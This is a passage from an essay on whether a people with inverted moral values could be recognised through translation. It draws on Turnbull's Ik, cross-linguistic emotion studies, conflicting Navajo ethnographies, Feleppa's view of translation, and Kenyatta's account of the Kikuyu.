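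The laughter at the baby comes closest to the valley. But people laugh at things they don't admire, and Turnbull doesn't say that anyone honoured a parent for letting a child burn itself. To show an inversion, he would have needed evidence that the Ik blamed people who pulled children away from the fire, and that they taught their sons not to be like such people. His account would have supported Lukes's point about survival, but it would not have shown that an alien morality can be unintelligible. Turnbull's readers had no trouble understanding the Ik as he described them, and he warned that Western societies were heading the same way.

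### Pleasant and unpleasant feelings

An interpreter relies on pride, shame and anger to recognise praise and blame, so it would help her to know whether all languages sort feelings in a similar way. In 2019 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and his colleagues published a study in *Science* of words for 24 emotions in 2,474 languages. They looked for what linguists call colexification, where one word covers two ideas. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which means both "humorous" and "odd", and Russian "ruka", which means both "hand" and "arm". If many languages use one word for the same two ideas, their speakers probably think of the ideas as closely related.

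Jackson and his colleagues found a good deal of variation. Persian has a word that covers grief and regret, while a word in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. But in all 20 language families they studied, how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling was and how much it aroused the body did most to separate one group of emotions from another. Smaller studies that use other methods also find that pleasantness matters a great deal. In *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean* (Park, Kikutani and colleagues, 2022), people sorted 30 emotion words by similarity, and the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings stood out most in both languages.

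This is encouraging for an interpreter, but she learns more from it about feelings than about values. A people may disapprove of joy at a funeral and think well of someone who feels ashamed, even though joy is pleasant and shame is not. The studies also don't show what makes people feel joy or shame, so the people of the valley could have exactly the same emotion words as we do and still feel proud of selling their brothers.

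Colexification alone also can't show which feelings are pleasant. If every dictionary had mistakenly swapped the words for joy and grief, hope and despair, and so on through the list, the same pairs of words would still share a form. The emotions would still fall into two groups, but with the labels reversed. We trust the labels because the people who made the dictionaries had watched speakers smile and weep, and had assumed that a smile usually meant to those speakers what it means to us.

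### Could an ethnographer bring home an inverted tribe?

The same problem affects the whole record. Curry and colleagues read English descriptions by ethnographers who had already decided which local words meant "good" and "shameful". An ethnographer who followed the principle of charity would correct her translation if her hosts seemed to say that it was wrong to feed one's children, and she would report that they approved of feeding children. The archive might therefore look similar whether or not inverted tribes existed, and the 961 favourable judgements might partly reflect how ethnographers translate.

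Two accounts of the Navajo in the archive show how much a fieldworker's interpretation can matter. Alfano and colleagues quote one ethnographer who says that the Navajo insist on the repayment of every debt and, outside the family, expect something in return for any help. They also quote John Ladd, the philosopher whose advice on finding a people's moral rules Lukes followed, who reports that the Navajo think of help as free and feel no moral obligation to return it. Where an American might have promised to repay a favour, one Navajo man thanked Ladd and told him he could do it again some day. The two writers may have known different families, or they may have watched similar exchanges and described them differently. A coder who had only the first account would record that the Navajo believe firmly in reciprocity.

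The American philosopher Robert Feleppa draws a more general conclusion in *Convention, Translation, and Understanding* (1988). Like Quine, he doubts that the facts always single out one correct translation. He suggests that a translator who pairs a foreign word with an English one is partly setting a rule for how the two groups of speakers deal with each other, not just reporting what the word already meant. Such a rule can still work well or badly. If Feleppa is right, the 961 judgements show that the rule "translate their moral praise as ours" has worked well in a great many places. It could have failed, as it would in the valley, where it would keep producing reports that kindness is wrong.

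The circularity is also limited, because ethnographers describe what people do as well as translating what they say, and charity doesn't prevent them from recording something shocking. The thefts in the archive are there because someone found them surprising. Turnbull published a book that made a whole people sound monstrous, and it sold very well. His mistake suggests that a fieldworker can be too uncharitable as easily as too charitable, and that other people can correct her by going back. So if a tribe like the one in the valley had existed, someone would probably have reported that its people honoured traitors, even if she had hesitated over the word for "honoured". The lack of such a report is evidence that inverted tribes are rare or nonexistent, but weaker evidence that they are impossible. It does little to rule out subtler differences that a translator could smooth over without noticing.

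Better evidence would come from dividing the translator's work between two teams. One team would watch how people treat those to whom they apply a word, and decide from the gifts, the lessons to children and the apologies whether it expressed praise or blame, without knowing what anyone had done to earn it. The other team would list the acts to which people applied the word, without seeing how anyone reacted. The teams would compare results only after both had finished. In the valley, the first team would report that "tavo" was high praise, and the second that it applied to burning puppies. In most places the two sets of results would presumably fit together, and this would be stronger evidence than the fit we find now, because neither team could have adjusted its results to make the people seem sensible. Such a study would still have to assume that people generally bring gifts to those they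 want to please, but not that they admire what we admire. Curry and colleagues could not have done this with the archive, since the same ethnographer usually did both jobs.

Another way around this problem is to ask people who grew up with both languages. A bilingual child doesn't learn either language by translating it into the other, so her opinion that "tavo" means "right" doesn't depend on a visitor's guesses. Some people in this position have become ethnographers. Jomo Kenyatta, later the first president of Kenya, studied anthropology in London and described his own people, the Kikuyu, in *Facing Mount Kenya* (1938). He defended the circumcision of girls, which missionaries were trying to stop, by explaining its place in initiation and community life. His English readers could follow the explanation and still think the practice cruel. But he was also trying to win them over, which gave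 him a reason to choose English words that would make Kikuyu values look familiar.
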